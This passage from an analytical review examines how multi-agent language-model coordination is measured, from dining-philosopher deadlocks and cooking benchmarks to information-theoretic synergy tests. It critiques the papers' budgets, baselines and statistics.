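If p is 0.8, this probability is 52 percent with three philosophers, 33 percent with five and 11 percent with ten. One philosopher who acts differently prevents deadlock, and a larger table is more likely to have one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari dropped three-philosopher games from the revised version because even random agents deadlocked in about 60 percent of them.

The meal rate is a better measure here than the deadlock rate, which alone doesn't show Gemini's benefit with ten philosophers and the default prompt. Random agents ate about 0.06 meals per philosopher per time step at both tables. Gemini's rate rose from 0.03 to 0.11, from half the random rate to almost twice it.

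### Inventing a rule and following one

One can conclude from these results that Gemini's ability to coordinate is fragile and came from the prompt. With the same model, forks and goal, a few lines of advice reduced deadlocks from 90 percent to 5 percent or less. Good coordination with one of the longer prompts would then be a prompt-specific effect. Crediting the model with the fixed-order solution would also be misleading, because the experimenters had written it down and a very short program could carry it out just as well.

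But a prompt is also the normal way to give agents a protocol. Drivers at a junction are still coordinating even though traffic law tells them who goes first. The default condition looks even harsher in light of Lehmann and Rabin's theorem, which shows that identical agents without messages can't be sure of success unless they make some choices at random. On this view, the experiment shows that Gemini reliably follows a protocol once it has one, which is what most users need.

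The theorem doesn't fully account for the failures, because DPBench's philosophers have names and can behave randomly. Being copies of one model could even help them. If all five independently adopted the rule "even numbers start on the right", they would agree without communicating. Some would then start on the right and others on the left, which would prevent the deadlock that occurs when they all choose the same action.

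The two conclusions concern different abilities. To invent a coordination rule, an agent has to work out for itself how to act differently from its neighbours, whereas to follow a rule, it has to understand the rule and stick to it. DPBench's conditions differ in how much they test each ability.

| Condition | What the experimenters supply | What the agents must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | The goal and the danger | A rule that all of them will use |
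| Three rounds of messages | Time to talk and a request to share plans | A rule, agreed through messages |
| Think about the neighbours | A prediction, a warning and a possible remedy | A way to settle who waits |
| Sometimes wait | The method of random delays | The timing |
| Fixed order | The complete rule | Obedience |

The minimal prompt is missing from the table because it doesn't ask the philosophers to coordinate at all.

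Only the first two conditions are reasonably clean tests of invention, and Gemini failed one and passed the other. Its success with three rounds of messages is the best evidence in DPBench that the agents can work out an arrangement for themselves, because the advice to share plans leaves open who should eat first. The success may also be an example of emergence from interaction, since the same agents nearly always failed when they couldn't talk before acting.

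The instruction to think about the neighbours is hard to classify. Its full text gives more guidance than its label indicates. It tells the philosophers that hungry neighbours will probably grab a fork, asks for an action that works even if the neighbours reason the same way, and suggests waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once. But it sets no order for taking forks and assigns no roles, so the agents still seem to have something to invent. An experiment in which groups of agents guess numbers uses a similar instruction.

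That last suggestion can be only part of the solution, because nobody would ever eat if all five philosophers waited whenever they expected a rush for the forks. The team ate about twice as many meals per step as random agents, so some philosophers must have grabbed forks while others held back. They may have used their names to decide who did which, or the split may have happened by chance.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari have published logs of every game, which could help to settle this. If philosopher 0 grabs first and philosopher 1 waits in most games, the agents have probably found a rule based on their names. If the roles change at random, the prompt has only made Gemini less predictable. Running the same prompt without the line about waiting would show how much of the improvement depended on that line.

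The evidence that the prompt affects deadlocks is strong but narrow. With only 20 games per prompt, the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16 percent even when no deadlocks occurred, so the differences among the three best prompts could be chance. The drop from 90 percent is far too large to be chance. But the prompt variations and longer discussions were tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve. GPT-5.2 started with a deadlock rate of 25 percent, and the same prompts might do much less for it or for the models that have since replaced it.

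DPBench also always uses philosophers and forks, so unlike renamed planning problems, it can't distinguish a solution the model invented from one it recalled. The puzzle appears in many programming courses, and Gemini's training data surely included solutions. The prompt may have only helped it recall one.

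## Teams compared with a single agent and with new partners

A team of language models can outperform a single agent without any coordination, because three agents get three attempts at a problem. Suppose that one agent solves a problem 35 percent of the time. If three agents try it independently, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.35)³ ≈ 73%.

A team that could recognize the right answer would double its success rate without its agents exchanging any messages about how to solve the problem. It is fairer to compare the team with a single agent that has the same total computing budget and can use it to work longer or make more attempts.

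Another control pairs an agent with a different partner instead of a copy of itself. Copies tend to make the same choices, which caused deadlocks in DPBench but can also help them coordinate. For instance, two copies may both follow the rule that the cook nearest the stove makes the soup. If they do badly with a partner that follows a different rule, their success together came from being alike.

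### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compares a single agent with four team structures. An extended version from 2026 covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The nine models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

- Three independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
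- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and combines their results, in up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

The orchestrator has less control than the central planner in MindAgent, because the agents under it choose their own actions.

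The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed. The hybrid team is missing because its scores are usually close to those of the other teams that communicate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (research for financial analysts) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
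| Workbench (email, calendars and other office work) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34 | 35 | 28 | – |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams did much better than a single agent on Finance Agent and much worse on PlanCraft. Financial research is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting has to happen in order, and a single agent can look up the recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item. In one example, a centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only one agent had necessary work.

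Most of the gain on Finance Agent didn't require coordination. The centralized team gained 28 percentage points, while independent agents, which never communicated, gained 20. Graders score these answers against a list of expected items, so three joined answers may cover more of the list than one.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on PlanCraft to communication, which uses up tokens that the agents need for reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the independent agents sent no messages and did worst of all. They may have run out of turns. Across the benchmarks, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while an independent team took 11.4, or fewer than four per agent. Three agents with four turns each can't finish a job that takes seven turns in a row. But centralized teams took about 28 turns, so a shortage of turns is a less likely explanation for their losses.

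### How equal the budgets were

The study matched all systems for "total reasoning tokens", with an average of 4,800 per attempt, but other figures in the paper suggest that teams used more. A single agent was limited to 10 cycles of reasoning and action, a decentralized team to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a centralized team to 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. The single agent and the centralized team had almost the same overall success rate (46.6 and 46.3 percent), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralized team must have used about 3.1 times as many tokens. The same calculation gives 4.8 times as many for the hybrid team. Perhaps the researchers didn't count messages as reasoning tokens.

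If teams did have the larger budget, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence against them, and their gains on Finance Agent are weaker evidence for them. Testing a single agent with 45 cycles on Finance Agent would be a useful check.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The table roughly fits this claim. Of the three benchmarks above that level, teams improved only on Workbench, by three points. The coefficient for the claim, that extra agents help less when the single agent is good, has p = 0.105 in a test that allows for having only six benchmarks. The researchers call the claim their most robust finding because they report p = 0.004 in that test, but that p-value belongs to a different coefficient, which shows that systems generally do better on tasks where a single agent does better.

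They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors cause in the agents' transcripts, but they are easy to misread as increases in the failure rate. Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, so independent agents failed only 1.2 times as often.

The study's formula for choosing a structure picked the best one in 87 percent of held-out cases from the same benchmarks. It did worse with newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the hybrid team didn't do best with any of them. The best team beat the single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with each Gemini model, so teams can still help better models on this task.

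### Sharing out the planning in CuisineWorld

In a kitchen task, "one agent" can mean one cook or one decision-maker. A lone cook can be in only one place at a time, however much computing its model uses, so comparing it with several cooks mostly measures the value of having more cooks. Measuring the value of separate decision-makers requires keeping the number of cooks the same.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested separate agents, a central planner and a mix of the two in CuisineWorld, MindAgent's kitchen game. In the mixed arrangement, a strong model writes a general plan whenever an order arrives, is completed or expires, and cheaper models choose each cook's actions with that plan in their prompts.

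| Who decides | Cooks | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 26 | $17.50 | 1.5 |
| Separate Llama 70B agents | 6 | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B agents with plans from GPT-4o | 6 | 42 | $15.00 | 2.8 |
| Llama 70B agents with plans from Claude | 6 | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o as central planner | 6 | 40 | $15.80 | 2.5 |
| Claude as central planner | 6 | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |

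Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the mixed arrangement is the most efficient. It completed the most orders per dollar, but Claude as central planner completed the most orders overall. Six Llama cooks with Claude's plans completed three times as many orders as one cook under Claude, and cost less.

The separate agents used only the weaker models, so these results don't show that separate decision-makers are worse than a central planner. Comparing the Llama teams with each other is fairer. With six cooks, Claude's plans nearly doubled output, while GPT-4o's plans added two orders. With three cooks, GPT-4o's plans raised the total from 22 to 41, so they could help, but not reliably in a larger team.

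The researchers also counted idle actions, which were less common with the mixed arrangement than with a central planner. As in ParaCook, less idling doesn't by itself mean better planning.

### Playing with a stranger

*LLM-Coordination*, which first appeared in 2023, tests language models in four games where all players share a goal. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but it is one of the few studies that compare how a model plays with a copy of itself and with a partner it has never met.

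In Overcooked-AI, two players make onion soup, and each delivery earns 20 points. The new partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores in five kitchens. Its scores with the new partner are averaged over the two starting positions.

| Kitchen | With a copy | With the imitation of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260 | 190 |
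| Coordination Ring | 140 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | 180 | 100 |
| Counter Circuit | 160 | 120 |

With a new partner, the score fell by about a fifth on average, though the paper concludes that language models are robust to new partners. It fell by almost half in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the players work in separate areas and have to pass everything across a counter. Some of that drop is probably due to the new partner being weaker. In the same kitchen, a program that had practised with an imitation of a human scored 59 and 77 from the two positions, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 120 and 80. GPT-4 Turbo's scores with the new partner come from a single game per position, so small differences mean little.

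The card game Hanabi shows more clearly how a team can score well because its members play alike rather than because they are skilled. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints to help each other play the cards in the right order. A program called SAD, which had learned by playing with itself, averaged 23.7 out of a possible 25 with a copy, but 11.3 and 8.0 with two versions of a differently trained program. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two partners.

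GPT-4 Turbo's score fell little or not at all when its partner changed, but it started much lower. Scores also depend on the partner's skill, and the new partners were excellent players, which could have hidden a loss of coordination. Each average covers only three games, so GPT-4 Turbo's advantage over SAD could be chance with the first partner, though it is clear with the second.

GPT-4 Turbo's Hanabi score also depended heavily on two extra prompting steps. Before each move, the researchers asked the model to interpret its partner's last action and, once it had chosen a move, to check that move for fatal mistakes. In games with a copy of itself, the model scored 13.3 with both steps, 10.3 without the interpretation step, and 4.3 with neither.

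To find out which part of coordination was hard, the researchers asked three multiple-choice questions about each of 66 situations from the four games. The questions covered the environment, the partner's intentions or needs, and the best next action. GPT-4 Turbo answered more than 80 percent of the environment questions correctly, but less than 40 percent of those about the best action. Some open models did worse than random guessing on the best-action questions. Yet GPT-4 Turbo played Overcooked-AI well. The questions came from deliberately difficult situations with one clear best action, whereas many moments in a real game allow several good ones.

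### Mixed teams of language models

The new partners in *LLM-Coordination* were game-playing programs. Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed different language models on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven mixed teams with an orchestrator scored lower than a team made up only of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. Six mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher on average.

Only one of these teams combined models from different companies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 agents, the team answered 17 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 37 percent for an all-Gemini team and 34 percent for an all-GPT-5 team. This gap would be expected if copies of a model work well together because they are alike, but it comes from a single pairing. The paper's scores for mixed teams also aren't entirely reliable. It gives the all-Claude Sonnet 4.5 team 32 percent in one place and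 implies 43 percent in another.

Partners can also differ in ability. Amayuelas and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write plans for CuisineWorld teams that combined strong and weak models. Claude had trouble working out from the game which cooks were more capable. When the experimenters added each model's action success rate to the prompt, the teams completed more orders per dollar.

### Kitchens that force cooperation

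A single cook can complete many of the orders in CuisineWorld, so a high score there doesn't prove cooperation. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents either agent from completing an order alone. One agent has the ingredients and the chopping board, while the other has the oven and the serving window. They share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe.

The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, based on how many actions one agent has to take for the other. GPT-4o completed 94 percent of the runs at level 1, 68 percent at level 3 and 4 percent at level 6. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88 to 6 percent. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. All ten models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

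Sun and colleagues also scored the process. They listed every valid sequence of actions for each task by hand. If a sequence has m actions, and an agent takes n actions that include the first D of them in the right order, its score is

(1 + β²)D / (m + β²n), with β = 0.95.

Only the highest-scoring sequence counts. An agent that completes 6 steps of an 8-step sequence in 10 actions scores 0.67, and one that completes all 8 steps without a wasted action scores 1.

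The same formula measures whether an agent asks for the right help and whether its partner responds correctly, whereas a success rate alone can't show which agent caused a failure. A request such as "put an apple on the counter" counts as correct if carrying it out would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as correct if the partner's actual actions raise it. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at making requests.

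The length of the harder tasks doesn't fully explain the decline. In a test with four models, Sun and colleagues scored five cooperative actions from level 3 tasks separately. The models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. When the researchers rearranged the recipe so that a later action came first, the models did considerably better on it. Evidently, the models could cooperate on that step but had trouble tracking their position in the recipe.

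The method works because these recipes allow few valid sequences. In an open-ended task, nobody could list every valid sequence, so an agent that found a clever new way to cooperate would get a low score.

### Rating the conversation

A language model can also judge how well the agents work together. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used this method for six types of task. The judge reads the agents' messages and plans, then rates their communication and planning on five-point scales. The average of the two ratings is the coordination score, which the results table gives on a scale up to 100.

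Coordination and success often diverged:

| Model | Minecraft: coordination | Minecraft: task | Coding: coordination | Coding: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.0 | 0.2 | 67.2 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 9.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |

In both tasks, the Llama model with the highest coordination score had the lowest task score. The same was true for writing research proposals, but those task scores were within one point of each other.

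Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that good coordination can't make up for a model's inability to carry out the task. A team may well plan sensibly and still fail to place a single block. But the judge may also have rated text highly because it sounded cooperative. One could distinguish between these explanations by giving the agents' plans to a program that carries out every step correctly. If the highly rated plans produced better buildings, the rating would be measuring the quality of the plans.

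*MultiAgentBench* also counts milestones, but this measure has a different flaw. If agent j contributes to nⱼ of M milestones, a team of N agents scores

(1/NM) Σ nⱼ.

Suppose that four agents reach eight milestones. The score is 8/32 = 0.25 if one agent does everything, and it is the same if each agent reaches two milestones alone. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a lone worker from a perfect division of labour, and it reaches 1 only if every agent contributes to every milestone.

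### Tracing which actions mattered

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a measure based on what the agents did. Its benchmark has 100 human-written tasks in which 3 to 20 agents cooperate in an online role-playing game. The agents have different skills and starting places and can coordinate only through chat.

The measure, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), is the share of a team's actions that the language model GPT-4.1 judges to have helped achieve the goal. GPT-4.1 first marks the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting a magic staff. It then goes back through the game one round at a time and marks each action that helped make an already marked action possible. In one game, a lumberjack gave logs to two other agents, who turned them into sticks and a staff. GPT-4.1 marked 12 of the team's 27 actions, so CCE was 0.44.

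Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average CCE, 0.32. That average includes the 48 percent of tasks it failed, each scored as 0. In its successful games, about 61 percent of its agents' actions contributed to success, whereas Shu and colleagues conclude from the overall average that less than a third did.

Shu and colleagues also report that CCE ranks their four main models in the same order whichever of three language models acts as judge. That order is also the order of the success rates. Dividing each average by the success rate gives the approximate CCE in successful games alone, and the agreement disappears:

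| Model | Tasks completed | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.62 | **0.65** | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | **0.65** | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.74** |

Each judge ranks a different model first. The models also succeeded on different tasks, so even a stable ranking might reflect which tasks were easy. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 actions, so the judgments aren't arbitrary, but they aren't precise enough to separate models whose scores are this close. CCE can still detect larger differences. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an additional test model, completed 38 percent of tasks, slightly more than GPT-5 Mini, but its CCE was 0.13, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5 Mini.

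CCE has several other limitations. A team that cooperates well for 40 rounds and fails at the last step scores 0. If three agents take 12 actions each, CCE is 12/36 whether one agent does all the useful work or each contributes four useful actions. Shu and colleagues define a separate score for each agent that would reveal the difference. An agent that guards the others against an attack that never comes may get no credit, even though posting a guard was sensible. Despite its name, the measure involves no causal experiment. The judge reads a record and decides what helped, and is instructed to be generous. Testing whether an action was necessary would require replaying the game without it.

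The benchmark's control experiments show the effect of coordination more directly. With Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary teams completed 19 of 35 tasks in each of three runs. Teams without chat completed about 8 of what seem to be the same 35 tasks, and a single agent with everyone's roles and items completed about 10. A shared plan written by people didn't help teams that couldn't talk, perhaps because they couldn't revise it when something went wrong.

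In the comparison with the single agent, each agent takes one action per round, so a team of ten gets ten actions for every one that the single agent gets. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem, but Shu and colleagues don't mention giving the single agent extra rounds. The teams without chat had as many agents and rounds as the ordinary teams, so their lower score is better evidence that the messages helped.

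## A statistical test for group-level coordination

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a test based on information theory to look for structure that a group has but its members lack. A success rate can't show whether such structure exists. The test measures how much the agents' behaviours together help predict what the group will do next, beyond what each agent's behaviour predicts alone. Riedl extended the study in 2026 with more models and checks.

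### Ten agents and a hidden number

Ten copies of a language model each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round, the only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. According to Riedl, groups of people solve this game reliably by taking on different roles.

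A group whose members all use the same strategy gets stuck. On the study's project page, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50 and they hear "too low". If they all then guess 6, the total is 60 and they hear "too high". They can go back and forth forever, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 55, some agents have to guess higher than others.

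The game has no steps, durations or shared tools, and no agent can block another, so it isn't a scheduling task. It can show whether copies of a model can behave differently from each other when they need to, but not whether they can schedule the work in a kitchen.

The main experiment used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt contains the rules, the agent's own earlier guesses and the feedback. The persona prompt adds a fictional identity, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt keeps the persona and tells the agent to think about what the other agents might guess.

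All three prompts recommend binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. This works well for a lone player, but ten copies of one model that follow it exactly make identical guesses. When Riedl simulated such agents, they generally solved the game only if the target was divisible by ten. The third prompt partly remedies this with an instruction to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to adjust guesses to "complement the group". The idea of complementary roles therefore comes from the experimenter, although the agents still have to work out who guesses higher.

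In 7,150 preliminary games with a shorter prompt, raising the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) from 0 to 1 also increased the odds of success by about 50 percent. Each additional group member reduced the odds by about 8 percent.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about an outcome Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known, then

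I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. It is zero only if X and Y are independent.

With two sources, this quantity doesn't show how the information is shared between them. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing it into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

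Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

Suppose two cooks share one chopping board, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to reach for it. The round goes well if exactly one cook reaches. The outcome is therefore the exclusive-or of two random bits, which is 1 when the bits differ. Knowing one cook's choice doesn't help predict the outcome, because the other cook is equally likely to reach or not. Each bit alone gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, but both together give 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

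Now suppose both cooks copy a single coin toss, and the outcome is the result of that toss. Either cook's action reveals the outcome completely, so the other's adds nothing. The total is again 1 bit, but all of it is redundant.

Most cases are less clear because ordinary mutual information provides only three numbers (one for each source and one for the pair), while the decomposition has four unknown parts. Researchers therefore need a separate definition of at least one part, usually redundancy. Williams and Beer take the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each possible outcome, then average these amounts across outcomes. A simpler definition, minimum mutual information, uses the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Both definitions give the expected answers for the two cooks.

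### Three measures for the guessing game

Riedl first subtracts a tenth of the target from every guess, which shows how far each agent is above or below an equal share. The sum of these differences is the group's error. Riedl then labels every value "low" or "high", depending on which half of the data it falls into.

The practical criterion comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. If V is the group's error and Xₖ is the position of agent k, the score is

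I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

This is what the group's current state predicts about its own next state, minus the sum of what each member predicts about it.

Rosas and colleagues illustrate a positive score with a row of random bits in which only the parity, whether the number of ones is odd or even, tends to persist from one step to the next. If the parity has a 90 percent chance of staying the same, it provides 0.53 bits of information about its next value. No single bit predicts anything, so the score is also 0.53 bits.

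Redundancy can make the score negative. Suppose ten agents move in lockstep and the group alternates between too high and too low. The group's current state predicts its next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit, but each agent's position predicts the group's next state equally well. The formula subtracts the same bit once for each agent, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Such a group could have some synergy without scoring above zero, so Rosas and colleagues treat a negative score as inconclusive. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the formula by adding back information that was subtracted too many times. For the ten agents, the correction adds 9 bits and brings the score to 0.

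The pairwise measure takes two agents' current positions as sources and their next positions as the outcome. Riedl calculates the synergy for all 45 pairs in a group and uses the median. This measure doesn't require defining the group's state, but it misses any synergy that involves three or more agents.

For triplets, Riedl calculates I₃, the information that three agents jointly provide about the group's next error. G₃ is I₃ minus the information provided by the best pair among the three. Adding a source can't reduce mutual information, so G₃ is never negative, and a positive value means little until it is compared with what chance would produce.

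### Shuffled data as a control

In a short game, unrelated series of numbers look slightly related. With 20 observations of two unrelated two-level variables, the estimated mutual information averages about 0.036 bits instead of 0. The practical criterion adds one such estimate and subtracts ten, so a group with no structure would score about −0.32. Riedl therefore compares each group with shuffled versions of its own data.

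There are two kinds of shuffling. The table shows both for three agents, with their guesses in the order A, B, C.

| Round | Real guesses | Agents shuffled | Blocks of rounds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 3 | 3, 7, 5 | 7, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 9, 6, 4 | 6, 4, 9 | 8, 6, 3 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 4 | 7, 4, 5 | 7, 5, 3 |
| 4 | 8, 6, 3 | 3, 8, 6 | 9, 6, 4 |

Shuffling the agents within each round leaves every total unchanged but removes stable roles. Agent A, which always guesses highest in the real data, no longer does so after the shuffle. If the score falls, it depended on which agent made each guess. Shuffling blocks of two rounds keeps the roles but breaks most of the links between one round and the next.

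Riedl's paper describes the time-based control in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the control preserves each agent's sequence but disrupts the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, the shuffle moves all the agents' guesses together, as in the table, so it preserves alignment within a round but disrupts each agent's sequence. The difference matters because only a control that keeps each agent's habits intact can show that a score comes from relations between agents.

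### Results with GPT-4.1

Riedl reports synergy under all three prompts. Combining the results of all groups gives p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for the practical criterion, overall and for each prompt. The pooled results for pairs and triplets are also highly significant. About 32 percent of individual groups pass the 5 percent significance threshold on the pairwise measure, and 20 percent pass it on G₃.

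The prompts differ more in the kind of structure they produce. In a separate statistical test, many groups showed stable differences between agents, more often with personas and most often when the agents also had to think about others. Groups given this last prompt also had the highest I₃, so their members' positions gave the most information about where the group was heading. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that I₃ divided by the uncertainty about the group's state was clearly above zero with this prompt (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴) but indistinguishable from zero with the other two. Riedl concludes that only the instruction to think about others turns the agents into a stable group with a shared direction.

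A high I₃ can mean that a group is predictably stuck rather than successful. Riedl also ran the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that solved the game only about 10 percent of the time. I₃ was significant in 15.8 percent of the Llama groups, compared with 2 percent of the GPT-4.1 groups, because they kept swinging between too high and too low.

The success rates of GPT-4.1 groups didn't differ significantly between the three prompts, although a similar instruction had nearly eliminated Gemini's deadlocks in the dining-philosophers game. Riedl estimated that the instruction indirectly improved success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to 7 (p = 0.053). He calls this result marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. In another analysis, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success,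 but groups with more of both succeeded more often (p = 0.014). This fits Riedl's view that a team needs a common direction as well as different roles.

Linking synergy to success is difficult because a game ends as soon as the group succeeds. Groups that perform poorly play longer and have more time to develop structure, so synergy can look harmful. Riedl measured synergy only in the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23 percent of groups that had already finished. The correction is reasonable, but ten rounds provide very little data per group.

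### Few individual passes and a tiny pooled p-value

On the practical criterion, 21 of 600 GPT-4.1 groups (3.5 percent) pass the 5 percent threshold, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. The evidence from this measure therefore comes entirely from combining the groups.

Many groups that each score slightly above their shuffled data can together provide strong evidence, even if none is significant on its own. Riedl used Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all groups. With 600 groups and no effect, the total averages 1,200. If every group had a p-value of 0.25, none would be individually significant, but the total would be 1,664 and the pooled p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶.

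But pooling also adds up small flaws in the control. If shuffled data score slightly too low for a reason unrelated to coordination, pooling 600 groups will make that error look highly significant. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the control has such flaws. About 3.3 percent of its groups passed individually, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.000. With a well-calibrated control, a value that close to 1 is as unlikely as one that close to 0. The real Llama groups must have scored systematically lower than their shuffled versions, probably because their oscillation made the agents redundant, so the comparison evidently measures more than synergy.

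Riedl's other main test subtracts the median score of the shuffled data from each group's score and checks whether the differences tend to be above zero. They do with the plain prompt (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), with personas (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) and, less clearly, with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.02). The typical difference is small. Once time trends are removed, the median difference is 0.073, and more than a quarter of the groups are below zero.

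The largest value is 4.88. With only two levels, the group's state can predict at most 1 bit about its future, so at least 3.88 must come from a very negative score in the shuffled data. This can happen in very short games, where chance makes nearly every agent look predictive. A positive corrected score therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a positive raw score. Rosas and colleagues proved that a raw score above zero is sufficient for emergence as they define it, but their proof doesn't cover a negative raw score that is less negative than the control.

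The appendix reports further checks of the practical criterion. With three levels instead of two, 5.8 percent of groups pass individually, and the pooled result remains highly significant. With only the first 15 rounds, about 5 percent pass, the share expected by chance, but the pooled p-value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With only the first ten rounds, the result is significant only for the prompt about others (p = 0.028), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the three prompts tested.

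The pairwise measure is more sensitive to the analysis. With two levels, the instruction to think about others had the smallest share of groups that passed, 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for the plain prompt and 44 percent for personas. This is hard to reconcile with the project page, where Riedl credits that instruction with "strong, sustained emergence capacity", since emergence capacity is the paper's name for the pairwise measure. With three levels, the p-values depend on what Riedl subtracts from the data first:

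| What is subtracted | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's time trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated binary-search agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

In this one-sided test, a p-value near 1 means that scores tended to fall below zero, so the two analyses disagree about which prompts produce synergy. Riedl considers the simulated agents the stricter baseline and takes the p-value of 0.025 as evidence that the instruction to think about others produces synergy. If that baseline is stricter, the same row is also evidence against the broader claim that synergy appears under every prompt. The practical criterion avoids this problem but has another.

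### Synergy without coordination

Agents that ignore each other can get a positive score on the practical criterion. Suppose that three agents each toss a coin to guess high or low. If most guess high, all of them hear "too high" and come down, so the next total is too low. The group's state predicts the next one perfectly, which gives 1 bit. Each agent is on the majority's side three quarters of the time, which gives about 0.19 bits. The score is

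1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43.

This is, by definition, synergy, but it comes from the game, which adds up the guesses and sends the result to every agent, and the agents only follow that feedback.

Shuffling the rounds doesn't control for this effect, because it destroys the link between the announcement and the next guess. Riedl's simulated binary-search agents don't control for it either, because they all behave identically. A better baseline would use agents that follow binary search with independent random variation, as copies of a model at temperature 1 might do. If GPT-4.1 groups scored higher than groups of these agents, that would be better evidence that members adapt to one another.

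The pairwise measure has a similar flaw, which comes from the definition of redundancy. Consider two unrelated agents, each of which chooses high or low at random and then repeats that choice in the next round. Together, their current positions give 2 bits about their joint next position, and each agent alone gives 1. Intuitively, each has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. But as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, recount, the definition by Williams and Beer assigns 1 bit of redundancy to two independent bits when the outcome is a copy of both. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit has to count as synergy:

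2 = 1 (redundant) + 0 + 0 + 1 (synergistic).

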